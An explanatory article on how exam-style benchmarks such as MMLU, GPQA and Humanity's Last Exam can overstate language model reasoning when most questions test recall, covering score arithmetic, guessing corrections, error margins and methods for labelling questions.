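# Why exam benchmarks can overstate language model reasoning when most questions test recall

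## What exam benchmarks measure, and what recall and reasoning mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule that researchers and developers use to compare artificial intelligence models. Exam benchmarks resemble school, university or licensing exams, and many consist entirely of multiple-choice questions. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, usually report the overall percentage of correct answers, called the headline score. Whether a high headline score is a sign that a model can reason, as many readers assume, depends on what it takes to answer the questions, which varies a great deal.

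*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives two example questions. In one, from MMLU, among the best-known exam benchmarks, the test-taker must name the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, choosing from appeal to ignorance, double negative, equivocation and burden of proof. Anyone who has met the term "appeal to ignorance" can answer at once, while others have little to go on beyond the ordinary meaning of "ignorance", which gives a fair hint.

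The other question comes from LogiQA, a set of logic questions from civil service exams. In it, investigators find that a special education programme for children aged three to five improves their chances at school, and conclude that a similar programme would do the same for all children. The option that exposes the flaw in this argument is that the investigators unknowingly included many children who had already had some other education. A solver has to notice that the other education might explain the children's success, which takes more than recalling a definition, and then check that the remaining options, such as the public cost of a national programme, don't undermine the conclusion.

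An exam that contains both kinds of question gives a mark for each, and the headline score adds the marks together.

### The main exams and where scores stand

A program scores a multiple-choice benchmark by comparing the letter the model picks with the answer key. The score is the percentage of matches, and the model's working doesn't count towards it. Random guessing would get 25% of four-option questions right on average, or 10% with ten options. Guessing rarely succeeds on short-answer questions, but a person or, often, another language model then has to judge whether each answer matches the key.

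*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) counts 14,042 questions in MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which covers subjects as varied as nutrition, management and philosophy. A later version, MMLU-Pro, has harder questions with ten answer options instead of four. MedQA draws on medical licensing exams. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes its questions as requiring a model to interpret patient information and pick a diagnosis, investigation or treatment.

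GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) covers biology, physics and chemistry. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) reports that experts in the field scored 65% on the full benchmark, while non-experts with unrestricted web access scored 34%, not far above what guessing would score. Developers often report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to *ExpHarness* (2026), it includes only questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong.

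*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the hardest of the group, with 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions. The research group Epoch AI counts over 100 subjects and nearly 1,000 contributing experts, who competed for a prize pool of $500,000.

The older exams no longer separate the best models. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the Humanity's Last Exam paper, reports that leading models score above 90% on MMLU. Scale AI, which built Humanity's Last Exam with the Center for AI Safety, no longer regards MMLU or GPQA results as strong signals of progress. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, replaced Humanity's Last Exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam. Claude Opus 5.5 led on HLE-Diamond at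 68%, with GPT-6 Astra at 64%. The company's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the original Humanity's Last Exam as legacy evaluations.

Developers have continued to present such scores as evidence of reasoning. Google's *Gemini* report, which announced the first human-expert performance on MMLU in 2023, called MMLU an "exam benchmark", but the 2026 model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists Humanity's Last Exam under "Reasoning". *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a paper on an Nvidia model, describes GPQA Diamond as a test of scientific reasoning and Humanity's Last Exam as an academic reasoning benchmark, but both descriptions appear in an appendix section titled "Knowledge and STEM". Scale AI itself describes Humanity's Last Exam more broadly, as meant to test both depth of reasoning and breadth of knowledge.

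### Two ends of one scale

The fallacy question and the flaw question differ in how much work comes between reading and answering them. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to define knowledge retrieval and reasoning. Knowledge retrieval means finding or recalling a relevant fact or concept and using it with little or no change. Reasoning means deriving something by combining or transforming the available information, for example by inference, calculation, comparison or keeping track of a changing state. Most tasks need some of both, so the two terms are the ends of a continuum.

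A solver answers a recall question mainly by retrieving a fact or definition, but must derive the answer to a reasoning question. Many questions require both. A medical question might require a candidate to recall which disease fits the symptoms and how it is usually treated, then infer from the patient's history that the usual treatment is ruled out.

Wang and colleagues sorted 24 benchmarks by what most of their questions require, labeling eight as knowledge and sixteen as reasoning. Some of the labels are debatable, as they acknowledge. They labeled GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro as reasoning, although both require substantial domain knowledge. The paper describes MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance questions, as testing complex reasoning, but they labeled it as knowledge. Because each label reflects only the majority of a benchmark's questions, a large minority may be of the other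 kind.

There is also some evidence of the distinction inside the models. Wang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct option from a model's internal state just before it began to answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe beat the best constant guess by 69 percentage points on SciQ, a set of science knowledge questions, but by only 11 on MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems. This fits the definition, since an answer that requires little transformation should be available early. However, the same model's margins were close on a biomedical knowledge set (22 points) and the logical reasoning set LogiQA (18 points), and the comparison covers only four benchmarks and three small models.

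Nwadike and colleagues use three categories to describe how a solver reaches an answer. Memorization is the nearly verbatim retrieval of a sequence of words seen before, and it tends to fail when the wording changes much. Comprehension is a learned association that survives a paraphrase, which is less than the word usually implies. Their example is a question about Sammy, who wants to go where the people are and can choose among places that include a race track, the desert and "populated areas". A solver can answer it just by associating "people" with "populated".

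On their account, reasoning is a search. The solver starts from the question *x* and moves through intermediate states, *s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁) and so on, until some state *s*ₖ passes a test, *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ) = 1, which means the search has reached its goal. Both the choice of each step and the number of steps depend on what the search has found so far. Following a fixed three-step recipe would not count as reasoning, however complex the steps.

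A solver can answer a recall question through memorization or comprehension, but a reasoning question needs search. The two schemes do not always match. For example, Sammy's question comes from CommonsenseQA, which Wang and colleagues count as a reasoning benchmark. The continuum is better for describing questions, and the three categories are better for describing how a solver handled them.

Search also explains why models now write so much before they answer. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, does a limited amount of sequential computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, so it cannot fit an arbitrarily long search into a single token. It can, however, write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue. These written steps are called the chain of thought, and a reasoning model is one trained to produce a long chain of thought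 before answering. When Wang and colleagues prompted 16 models to work step by step, average scores on the reasoning benchmarks rose for 14 of them. Scores on the knowledge benchmarks rose for 9, which was not statistically distinguishable from no change. Writing out steps helps most on questions that take several steps to answer. It does not turn a recall question into a reasoning question, because a model can write three paragraphs on informal logic and then give the same name it would have given without them.

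### Difficulty and prior exposure

A question can be very hard and still test only recall. One art history question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for the man who, as the novelist Kurt Vonnegut noted, looks like a porcupine in all the pictures. The answer is Saint Sebastian, whom painters show full of arrows, and Nwadike and colleagues use the question as an example of memorization. Some of the exam's physics questions also test recall. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason in physics, started with 144 exact-answer questions from the exam and kept 99 after a manual review. The review removed questions that did not need multi-step physical reasoning, including some that asked for the exponents on particular terms in little-known theories.

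Half of the questions in HLE-Diamond test knowledge and half test reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but 58% and 50% respectively on the knowledge half, according to Artificial Analysis. The recall questions lowered their overall scores, so a large share of recall questions doesn't always inflate a score. The effect depends on how well known the facts are.

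Reasoning questions can also be easy. The grade-school mathematics word problems in GSM8K each take several steps to solve, but most adults would find them easy.

Some benchmarks try to screen out recall by removing questions that a search can answer. The Challenge part of ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, keeps only those that simple retrieval and word-association programs got wrong. A model trained on far more text may still recall the answers, so *ExpHarness* is too quick to infer that these questions require reasoning. Similarly, the non-experts' failure on GPQA's "Google-proof" questions shows that a lay person with a browser cannot find the answers, but a chemist may already know them.

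Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It depends on how a particular model was trained, not on whether a question calls for recall or reasoning. If a model learned about Saint Sebastian from books on painting and never saw the exam, it can recall the answer without contamination. Training on the LogiQA question and its answer can also let a model get that reasoning question right without reasoning.

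Nwadike and colleagues also describe a milder form of contamination, in which the model has seen many problems of the same type. A model that has seen three grade-school mathematics problems in training may need real search to solve a fourth, but after 10,000 it may solve the next by habit. They count this as a collapse of reasoning into comprehension, which seems right for problems that differ only in their names and numbers. The line is harder to draw for more varied problems, since people also learn mathematics by working through thousands of problems. The extent of contamination needs to be measured separately for each benchmark.

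The same question can therefore be a reasoning question for one solver and a recall question for another. In one problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition, twelve letters, A to L, are randomly grouped into six pairs. Each pair is written in alphabetical order as a two-letter "word", and the six words are listed alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G, and to give the answer as the numerator plus the denominator of the reduced fraction. A newcomer must work out that there are 10,395 ways to form the pairs. A practised contestant remembers the formula for that and only has to work out the 1,920 favourable cases. A model whose training data included the solution needs only to recall the number 821.

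Nwadike and colleagues write that memorization and comprehension alone are not enough to answer the LogiQA question, which is true for a solver who has never seen it. Anyone who labels a question as recall or reasoning assumes a certain kind of solver, usually an educated person seeing the question for the first time.

### Human and machine candidates

Exams for people can test recall as a sign of broader learning, because people memorise slowly and learn other things along the way. Knowing the names of drugs and diseases is useful in itself, but it is also good evidence of a medical candidate's training. A candidate who knows thousands of them has almost certainly spent years in lectures and on wards, and has practised judgement there as well.

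A language model has trained on much of the written record, so it can easily learn a definition that appears in hundreds of textbooks without spending years on a hospital ward. A student who correctly names the appeal to ignorance has probably taken a logic course and done exercises, whereas a model may give the same answer mainly because the phrase is common in text. Recall questions are sound evidence of knowledge for both, but they are weaker evidence of reasoning for the model, because the link between recall and reasoning comes from how people are educated.

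Fodor argues more generally that developers too often assume a task that takes intelligence in a human will also measure it in a model. The field's history has many counterexamples, including chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Similarly, coaching raises people's scores on parts of an IQ test, but the scores then predict performance on other tasks less well. He also points to a result on GPQA. Human experts did four times as well as non-experts on the difficult questions and only twice as well on the easier ones, whereas language models scored about the same on both. Fodor takes this as a sign that the models answered differently from people, perhaps by using superficial heuristics. It is plausible that they answered differently, but the result doesn't show that they used superficial heuristics, since a topic that few people study may still be well covered in text. The result is also limited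 to models from 2023.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) shows the mismatch more clearly. It tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related prompts. Such lapses would be startling in a person with an expert's exam results. However, 73% of the errors were failures of visual perception, so they are evidence about whether human expectations carry over to models, but much weaker evidence about how models handle a written argument.

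None of this means that current models cannot reason. Fodor concluded in early 2025 that language models lacked robust competence in many reasoning tasks, but that is hard to reconcile with later work. Kelly and colleagues mention machine-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, two of the most famous problems in mathematics. A high MMLU score could come from recall, but this work could not, because there was no known answer to recall.

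## How recall questions raise a headline score

A headline score is an average over all of a benchmark's questions, so each kind of question counts in proportion to its number. Suppose that every question on an exam is either a recall question or a reasoning question. Let *p* be the recall share, meaning the fraction that are recall questions. Let *K* be a model's accuracy on the recall questions and *R* its accuracy on the reasoning questions. The headline score *H* is then

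*H* = *pK* + (1 − *p*)*R*

Subtracting *R* from both sides gives the amount by which the headline score exceeds the reasoning score:

*H* − *R* = *p*(*K* − *R*)

A headline score greatly overstates a model's reasoning only when recall questions make up a large share of the exam and the model is much better at recall than at reasoning. If a model does equally well on both kinds of question, its headline score is an accurate measure of its reasoning even when almost all the questions test recall. When an exam has few recall questions, they raise the score only slightly, even for a model that is far better at recall.

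The same arithmetic applies however a benchmark is divided. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) express the overall score as a sum of group scores, each weighted by the size of its group. They then removed some questions from the overrepresented groups in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Scores stayed fairly steady where models had done about equally well across groups, as on the yes-or-no question set BoolQ, but changed substantially where performance had been uneven, as on the medical set PubMedQA.

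### Two models, two rankings

Imagine an exam with 80 recall questions and 20 reasoning questions. (The split is invented, and finding a real exam's recall share means labelling its questions.) Two models take it:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 80 recall questions | 95% | 85% |
| Accuracy on 20 reasoning questions | 40% | 70% |
| Headline score | 84% | 82% |
| Average giving each kind equal weight | 67.5% | 77.5% |

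On an exam with 80 recall questions and 20 reasoning questions, Model A gets 76 recall and 8 reasoning questions right, for a total of 84. Model B gets 68 and 14, for a total of 82. Model A ranks first, although B scores 30 percentage points higher on the reasoning questions (70% against 40%). A's headline score is 44 points above its reasoning score, while B's is 12 points above.

Recall questions make up 80% of the exam, so model A's 10-point lead on them adds 8 points to its headline score, while model B's 30-point lead on reasoning adds only 6 because reasoning questions make up the other 20%. The two models would tie if recall questions made up 75% of the exam, and B would score higher if they made up less.

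Recall questions can also make a new version of a model appear to reason better than the last. Suppose 80% of an exam's questions test recall and 20% test reasoning. If the new version improves from 85% to 95% on the recall questions, its headline score rises by 8 points with no change in reasoning. To gain those 8 points from reasoning alone, it would have to improve by 40 points on the reasoning questions, say from 40% to 80%.

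Giving the two kinds of question equal weight puts Model B ahead by 10 points. This correction makes each reasoning question count four times as much as each recall question, so it isn't neutral. Someone whose queries are four-fifths simple look-ups has good reason to prefer Model A. The headline score is a reasonable forecast for work with the same mix of questions as the exam, but it is a mistake to read it as a reasoning score.

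Changing the weights on real benchmarks can also change model rankings, though often less dramatically. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell how urgently a patient needs care. Giving its four levels of urgency equal weight lowered every model's accuracy and moved some models by up to three places, but the new ranking correlated at 0.93 with the old one. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found more instability in the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combines six benchmarks. Weighting the six at random changed the top model 38% of the time. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 models on MATH, the leaderboard's mathematics benchmark. Neither example separates recall from reasoning.

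### Correcting for guessing

All the scores in the table include some lucky guesses, which make up a larger part of a low score than of a high one. Suppose a model knows or can work out a fraction *k* of the answers and picks at random among *M* options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*M*. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, use this model to simulate exam candidates. Solving for *k* gives the usual correction:

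*k* = (accuracy − 1/*M*) / (1 − 1/*M*)

Here 1/*M* is the guessing floor, the score expected from random choice. With four options, the correction lowers A's score on the reasoning questions from 40% to 20% and B's from 70% to 60%. This implies that A worked out 4 of the 20 answers and guessed another 4 correctly from the remaining 16, while B worked out 12 and guessed 2 correctly from the remaining 8. B's reasoning score was less than twice A's before the correction and is three times A's after it.

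The correction is equivalent to an exam rule that deducts 1/(*M* − 1) of a point for each wrong answer. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace the rule to a 1924 paper by Holzinger. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, apply the correction to language models because some subjects in their tests have three options per question and others have four. They correct each subject's score separately, then weight all subjects equally.

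If all questions have the same number of options, the correction widens the gaps between models but, as Pink and colleagues point out, cannot change their order. Model A still leads on the corrected headline score, by about 79% to 76%. The order can change when the number of options varies between questions. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how models understand audiovisual art, applies the correction to each question separately. Its formula deducts a full point for a wrong answer on a two-option question but only a ninth of a point on a ten-option question.

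According to Kanzow and colleagues, the main criticism of the rule is that it assumes a candidate either knows the answer or guesses blindly. Many candidates know enough to rule out some of the options. A model that always eliminates two of four options and then guesses will score 50%, which the formula turns into 33%, even though the model never knew which answer was right.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes measuring the points that models gain by elimination. It pools the options from several questions. With five four-option questions, for example, a model must find each answer among 20 options, and the expected score from random guessing falls from 25% to 5%. A model that recognises the right answers loses nothing, provided no other option in the pool also fits the question, but a model that had been picking the least implausible of four options may now choose wrongly.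 Some of the points it loses may have come from reasoning, since ruling out options can take careful argument. The simple correction for guessing is therefore best used as a rough adjustment, mainly to avoid treating 40% on a four-option test as far above zero.

### When the excess is small or negative

Accuracy on recall questions cannot exceed 100%, so the headline score can be at most *p*(1 − *R*) above the reasoning score. On the invented exam, a model that gets 40% of the reasoning questions right could have a headline score up to 48 points above its reasoning score. For a model that gets 95% right, the difference is at most 4 points.

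A reader who knows only the headline score and the recall share can use the same limit to find the lowest possible reasoning score, (*H* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). On the invented exam, a headline score of 84% could come with a reasoning score anywhere from 20% to 100%. At 96%, the reasoning score must be at least 80%. A near-perfect headline score therefore rules out poor results on the reasoning questions, even when the recall share is high. Contamination may still have raised accuracy on both kinds of question.

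When models have nearly mastered the recall questions, the headline score understates the differences in their reasoning. Two models that both get 100% on recall will still rank in the right order, because only reasoning separates them. But if reasoning questions make up 20% of the exam, a 30-point gap in reasoning becomes a 6-point gap in the headline score, which a reader might dismiss as minor.

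If the recall questions ask about rare facts, *K* can be lower than *R*, and the headline score then understates reasoning. A model that scores 30% on the 80 recall questions and 60% on the 20 reasoning questions has a headline score of 36%, 24 points below its reasoning score. Artificial Analysis found a smaller gap of this kind on HLE-Diamond, where Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored lower on the knowledge half than on the reasoning half.

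A low headline score is therefore as ambiguous as a high one. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) recommends that benchmarks report separate retrieval and reasoning indices alongside the headline score. Its method derives them from the question text before any model takes the test. The indices can help show whether a subject is hard because it requires deep inference or because it requires knowledge of rare facts.

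### The margin of error on a small sub-score

Splitting a score in two means each part is based on fewer questions. On the invented exam, each reasoning question moves the reasoning score by 5 points, while each recall question moves the recall score by 1.25. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, has some groups of only 10 questions, so one more correct answer adds 10 points to the group's score. The paper cautions that these steps show how finely a score can vary and don't measure its statistical uncertainty.

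Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, estimates that uncertainty by treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. For an accuracy *R* on *N* questions, the standard error is √(*R*(1 − *R*)/*N*), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. Model A's 40% on 20 questions has a standard error of 11 points and a margin of about 21 points either way. Model B's margin is about 20 points.

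Even these margins are doubtful, because the formula relies on an approximation that works well only for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of various sizes and found that, with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The problem is most obvious when a model gets all 20 questions right, since the formula then gives a margin of zero. One of the replacements they recommend is the Wilson interval, whose two ends are

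[*R* + *z*²/2*N* ± (*z*/2*N*)√(4*NR*(1 − *R*) + *z*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*N*), with *z* = 1.96

The 95% confidence interval for 20 right out of 20 runs from 84% to 100%. For Model A's 8 out of 20, it runs from 22% to 61%, which includes the 25% expected from guessing. Someone choosing at random would get 8 or more right about one time in ten, so A's result is weak evidence that it can answer any of the reasoning questions except by luck.

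The comparison between the models is also uncertain. With only the two reasoning scores, the 30-point gap has a margin of error of about 29 points. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question instead, which usually reduces the margin because models tend to miss the same questions. If B correctly answered the same 8 questions as A, plus 6 more, the margin would fall to just over 20 points, and B's lead would be fairly convincing.

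A's 2-point lead in the headline score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so it is no evidence that A would win on a fresh set of questions with the same mix. Equal weighting keeps the recall questions from dominating the score but makes it noisier, because half of the average then comes from only 20 questions. B's 10-point lead under equal weighting has a margin of error of about 15 points.

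Reducing the margin of error on a 40% reasoning score to 5 points takes about 370 reasoning questions, or about 1,850 questions in all if the exam keeps its 80:20 mix. A simple pass mark is also less reliable on a short exam. Pink and colleagues simulated exams with five-option questions and set the pass mark at the score expected from someone who knows half the answers. Candidates who knew only 40% of the answers passed 31% of the time with 20 questions, but less than 7% of the time with 100.

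Detecting small differences between models takes even longer tests. In an example with plausible but invented figures, Miller calculates that a test needs about 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five. With 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, and one answer per question from each model, the smallest difference it could detect that reliably is about 13 points. Collecting ten answers to each question lowers this to 7.5 points.

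Developers and researchers rarely publish margins of error. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. A reader who wants the margin of error on a reasoning score will usually have to calculate it, which requires knowing how many reasoning questions the benchmark contains.

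## Labelling questions as recall or reasoning

Few benchmarks mark their questions as recall or reasoning, so anyone who wants separate scores usually has to label the questions first. The quickest method is to label whole subjects, such as counting mathematics as reasoning and history as recall, but most subjects contain both kinds of question. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the 303 chemistry questions in MMLU range from recalling knowledge to solving problems. Subject labels also confuse the type of question with the model's training data. A model trained on little chemistry may score badly on chemistry questions even if most of them test recall.

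A benchmark's writers can avoid this by writing the two kinds of question separately. For *ChemInsight* (2026), chemists wrote 203 multi-step questions and a set of simpler questions that each test one skill, such as recognising a molecular structure. If a model fails a multi-step question, its results on the simpler set can suggest which skill it lacks. Both sets ask for free-form answers, so a difference in answer format can't explain a difference in scores. But most labellers work with existing benchmarks, whose questions are already written.

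### Expert labels

Experts often label questions on a scale of cognitive levels. The best-known scale is Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers have used since the 1950s. Its current version runs from remembering and understanding, through applying and analysing, to evaluating and creating. Experts are useful as labellers mainly because they know what people in their field learn by heart. An outsider may think a question requires a hard calculation when every student has memorised the result.

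*QUARCH* (Prakash, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a similar scale to label 2,671 questions on computer architecture, the design of processors and memory systems. Experts assigned each question a primary skill (recall, analyse, design or implement) and, if it needed more than one, a secondary skill.

The paper shows how one topic, branch prediction, can produce all four kinds of question. Processors guess which way a program will branch and keep a table of where earlier branches led. A recall question asks what the table stores to confirm a match. An analysis question asks which of two components will give better performance if both make the same predictions. A design question asks for a prediction system that suits a particular processor, and an implementation question asks the solver to build it in a simulator.

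| Model | Recall | Analyse | Design | Implement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 73% | 79% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 71% | 74% | 66% |
| GPT-5, non-reasoning version | 86% | 49% | 57% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 49% | 50% | 41% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 35% | 26% | 28% |

These models, which newer ones have since overtaken, score almost the same on recall but differ widely on all other questions. About 58% of the questions test recall, so the overall score would exceed the reasoning score by about 30 points for Llama 4 Maverick but by only 9 for GPT-5.2.

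Some of the gap between recall and reasoning scores may come from the question format. Nearly all the recall questions are multiple choice, and nearly all the reasoning questions are free response. GPT-5.2 scored 88.4% on recall and 88.5% on multiple choice, but 73.2% on the three reasoning skills combined and 73.5% on free response. The skill and format labels divide the questions in almost the same way, so we can't tell from these scores whether skill or format matters.

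We can estimate part of the format's effect. Correcting for guessing lowers GPT-5.2's recall score to about 85%. Grading also matters, because a language model graded the free responses and counted partly correct answers as wrong. When Prakash and colleagues replaced the grader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2's reasoning score rose to 79%. Together, the two adjustments cut its gap from 15 points to about 6, but they cut Llama 4 Maverick's only from 51 points to 48. The format could therefore explain much of the stronger model's gap, but is unlikely to explain the weaker model's.

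The labels seem to capture a real difference. The reasoning version of GPT-5 beat the non-reasoning version by 24 points on the reasoning questions but by only 3 on recall. The gap was just as small on ChemBench, a set of 2,634 chemistry questions, where the reasoning model o1 scored 64% and GPT-4o scored 61%. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* suggests this is because test-takers can often eliminate options without working through the chemistry. An expert who labels a question by its subject matter may call it reasoning even though it can be answered by elimination, so labellers should look at the options as well as the question.

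### Labels from language models

Having experts label every question is too slow and expensive for benchmarks with tens of thousands of questions. One solution is to train a classifier on a smaller set of expert labels, as researchers have done for medical exams. The classifier costs little to run and applies the same standard to every question, but it also reproduces the experts' mistakes and may not work in fields its training examples didn't cover.

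Another solution is to have a general-purpose language model label the questions using written definitions. This requires little or no training data, and anyone can read and challenge the definitions. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, used this method in an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks. Their prompt defines a knowledge question as one that a solver answers by retrieving a fact, definition, standard setting or procedural step. An analytical question requires reasoning about a scenario, extracting structured information from a text, or working through several steps of inference. Under these definitions, a question isn't a knowledge question just because it is multiple choice. Four models labelled a sample of 2,155 questions after seeing six worked examples, and a majority vote decided each label.

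More than 95% of the questions were knowledge questions in four of the benchmarks: RedSage-Bench, CyberMetric, SecBench and the computer security part of MMLU. In AthenaBench, more than 95% were analytical.

The AthenaBench figure is doubtful, because 3,000 of its 8,100 questions come from a part that Berriche and colleagues describe as a knowledge test. Either the sample included very few of those questions or the models labelled most of them as analysis. Some labels were also fixed in advance, because the prompt lists matching a software vulnerability to its type in a standard catalogue of weaknesses as an analytical task. That task makes up another 2,000 AthenaBench questions. Some of these need careful reading, but if the description mentions cross-site scripting, a solver may only have to remember that cross-site scripting is number 79 in the catalogue.

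People checked other parts of the audit, including the grading and the corrections to answer keys, but not these labels. All four labelling models were also among the ten that the audit tested. Berriche and colleagues therefore treat the labels as an estimate of what the benchmarks cover and don't use them to calculate separate scores.

Their results by benchmark give a rough idea of what separate scores would show. With standardised prompts and scoring, the ten models averaged between 82% and 92% on the four knowledge-heavy benchmarks and 58% on AthenaBench. Within AthenaBench, they averaged 83% on the knowledge test and 64% on matching vulnerabilities to weaknesses. The lower score on matching is expected, but the format may explain part of the gap, because the knowledge test offers five options while the matching task requires an exact code. AthenaBench also accounted for 795 of the 1,140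 questions that the audit flagged for possible answer-key errors, so some of the answers marked wrong there may have been correct.

A single dimension accounted for 95% of the variation in scores across the audit's 23 tasks. Models that did well on knowledge tasks therefore mostly did well on analytical tasks too, and splitting the tasks this way did little to separate specialists from generalists.

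Technical faults can also look like a lack of knowledge. Gemma 4 scored 8% on AthenaBench's knowledge test with the original set-up and 86% with the standardised one. That difference is much larger than most gaps between recall and reasoning, so it is worth checking how many answers the scoring program failed to read before interpreting a low score on either kind of question.

### Rating several demands

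A question that needs both specialist knowledge and careful inference doesn't fit either label well. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead rate each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical and quantitative reasoning, five cover knowledge of different fields, and two cover other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks using written rubrics, and the researchers compared its ratings with people's.

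The same scales can describe a model's abilities, so they can help predict and explain its failures. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question requires level 4 on the second ability and the model is only at level 2, and its strength on the third ability doesn't make up for that.

Zhou and colleagues found that many common benchmarks don't measure what their designers say they do. Some lack sensitivity, meaning that they have too few questions at some levels of the ability they test. A test with only easy reasoning questions can't show where a strong model's reasoning fails. Others lack specificity because they also require other abilities. If a logic test requires knowledge of law, a low score could come from weak logic or from not knowing the law.

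The results for the 15 tested models also give some support for treating knowledge and reasoning separately. Scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size, whereas logical and quantitative reasoning improved in models that write long chains of thought.

Rating the questions takes little work once the rubrics exist. *Scales++* (2025) used GPT-4o to rate questions on 16 dimensions and choose small but informative subsets of a benchmark. Calculating the share of recall questions is harder, because someone has to decide how much reasoning a question can require and still count as recall. A small change in that threshold could move many questions from one category to the other.

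### A borderline question

One RedSage-Bench question asks for the total length of an internet packet, including its 20-byte header and 32-byte payload. The options are 84, 52, 60 and 72.

A careful labeller could call this recall. The only fact involved is that the total includes both parts, which is given in the question, and adding 20 to 32 is trivial. The audit's prompt supports this reading, since its instruction is to choose "knowledge" if a single fact or definition produces the answer.

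Another careful labeller could call it reasoning, because the solver has to calculate the packet's length rather than recall it, and QuArch's definition of analysis includes calculating. But according to the prompt that accompanies the definition, recall questions usually take a single step, and this one does, so the definition doesn't settle which label is right.

The two labellers agree on how to solve the question but disagree on whether one easy addition counts as reasoning, which depends on the definition. A rule such as "ignore any arithmetic that a ten-year-old could do mentally" would settle this case and many like it. On the demand scales, the question would probably get low ratings for both knowledge and quantitative reasoning, which describe it better than either label.

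The original answer key says 60, which is wrong. A model that adds correctly loses the mark, whichever label the question has.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of questions that two labellers label the same way. It can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If two labellers each mark a random 95% of questions as recall, they will agree on 90.5% of all questions on average (0.95² + 0.05²).

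Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In one of the audit's checks on answer keys, two people agreed on 94% of 50 cases, but kappa was 0.68. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 81% of cases by chance. Their actual agreement was 13 percentage points higher, out of a possible 19.

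The audit reports a Fleiss's kappa (the version of kappa for more than two labellers) of 0.753 for the knowledge and analysis labels. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.66 to 0.87. Researchers usually call such values substantial agreement, but the sample makes them easier to reach. It combines benchmarks of almost entirely short factual questions with others that present long threat reports, and the two are easy to tell apart. Agreement could be much lower within a benchmark where most questions resemble the one about the packet.

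A high kappa also doesn't show that the labels are right. Language models learn from much of the same text, so four of them can easily make the same mistake. A better check is to have several experts label a random sample without seeing the models' labels, then report agreement both among the experts and between the experts and the models. If the experts often disagree, the definitions of recall and reasoning need revising before the models' labels can be judged.

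### Why length is a poor guide

Question length is easy to measure, but it is an imperfect guide to whether a question tests reasoning or recall. Reasoning questions are often longer because they need space to set out a scenario. *QCBench* (2025) uses question length to sort its 350 quantitative chemistry problems by difficulty.

A short question can require a lot of reasoning. One of Zhou and colleagues' examples gives four statements about how categories overlap, such as "some B are C", and asks what follows about two of the categories. It fits in a sentence, yet they suggest it might rate 4 for logical reasoning. A question can also be long without requiring much reasoning. An exercise with ten simple additions that gives credit only if all ten answers are right is longer and harder than a single addition because there are more chances to slip, but no step needs more reasoning.

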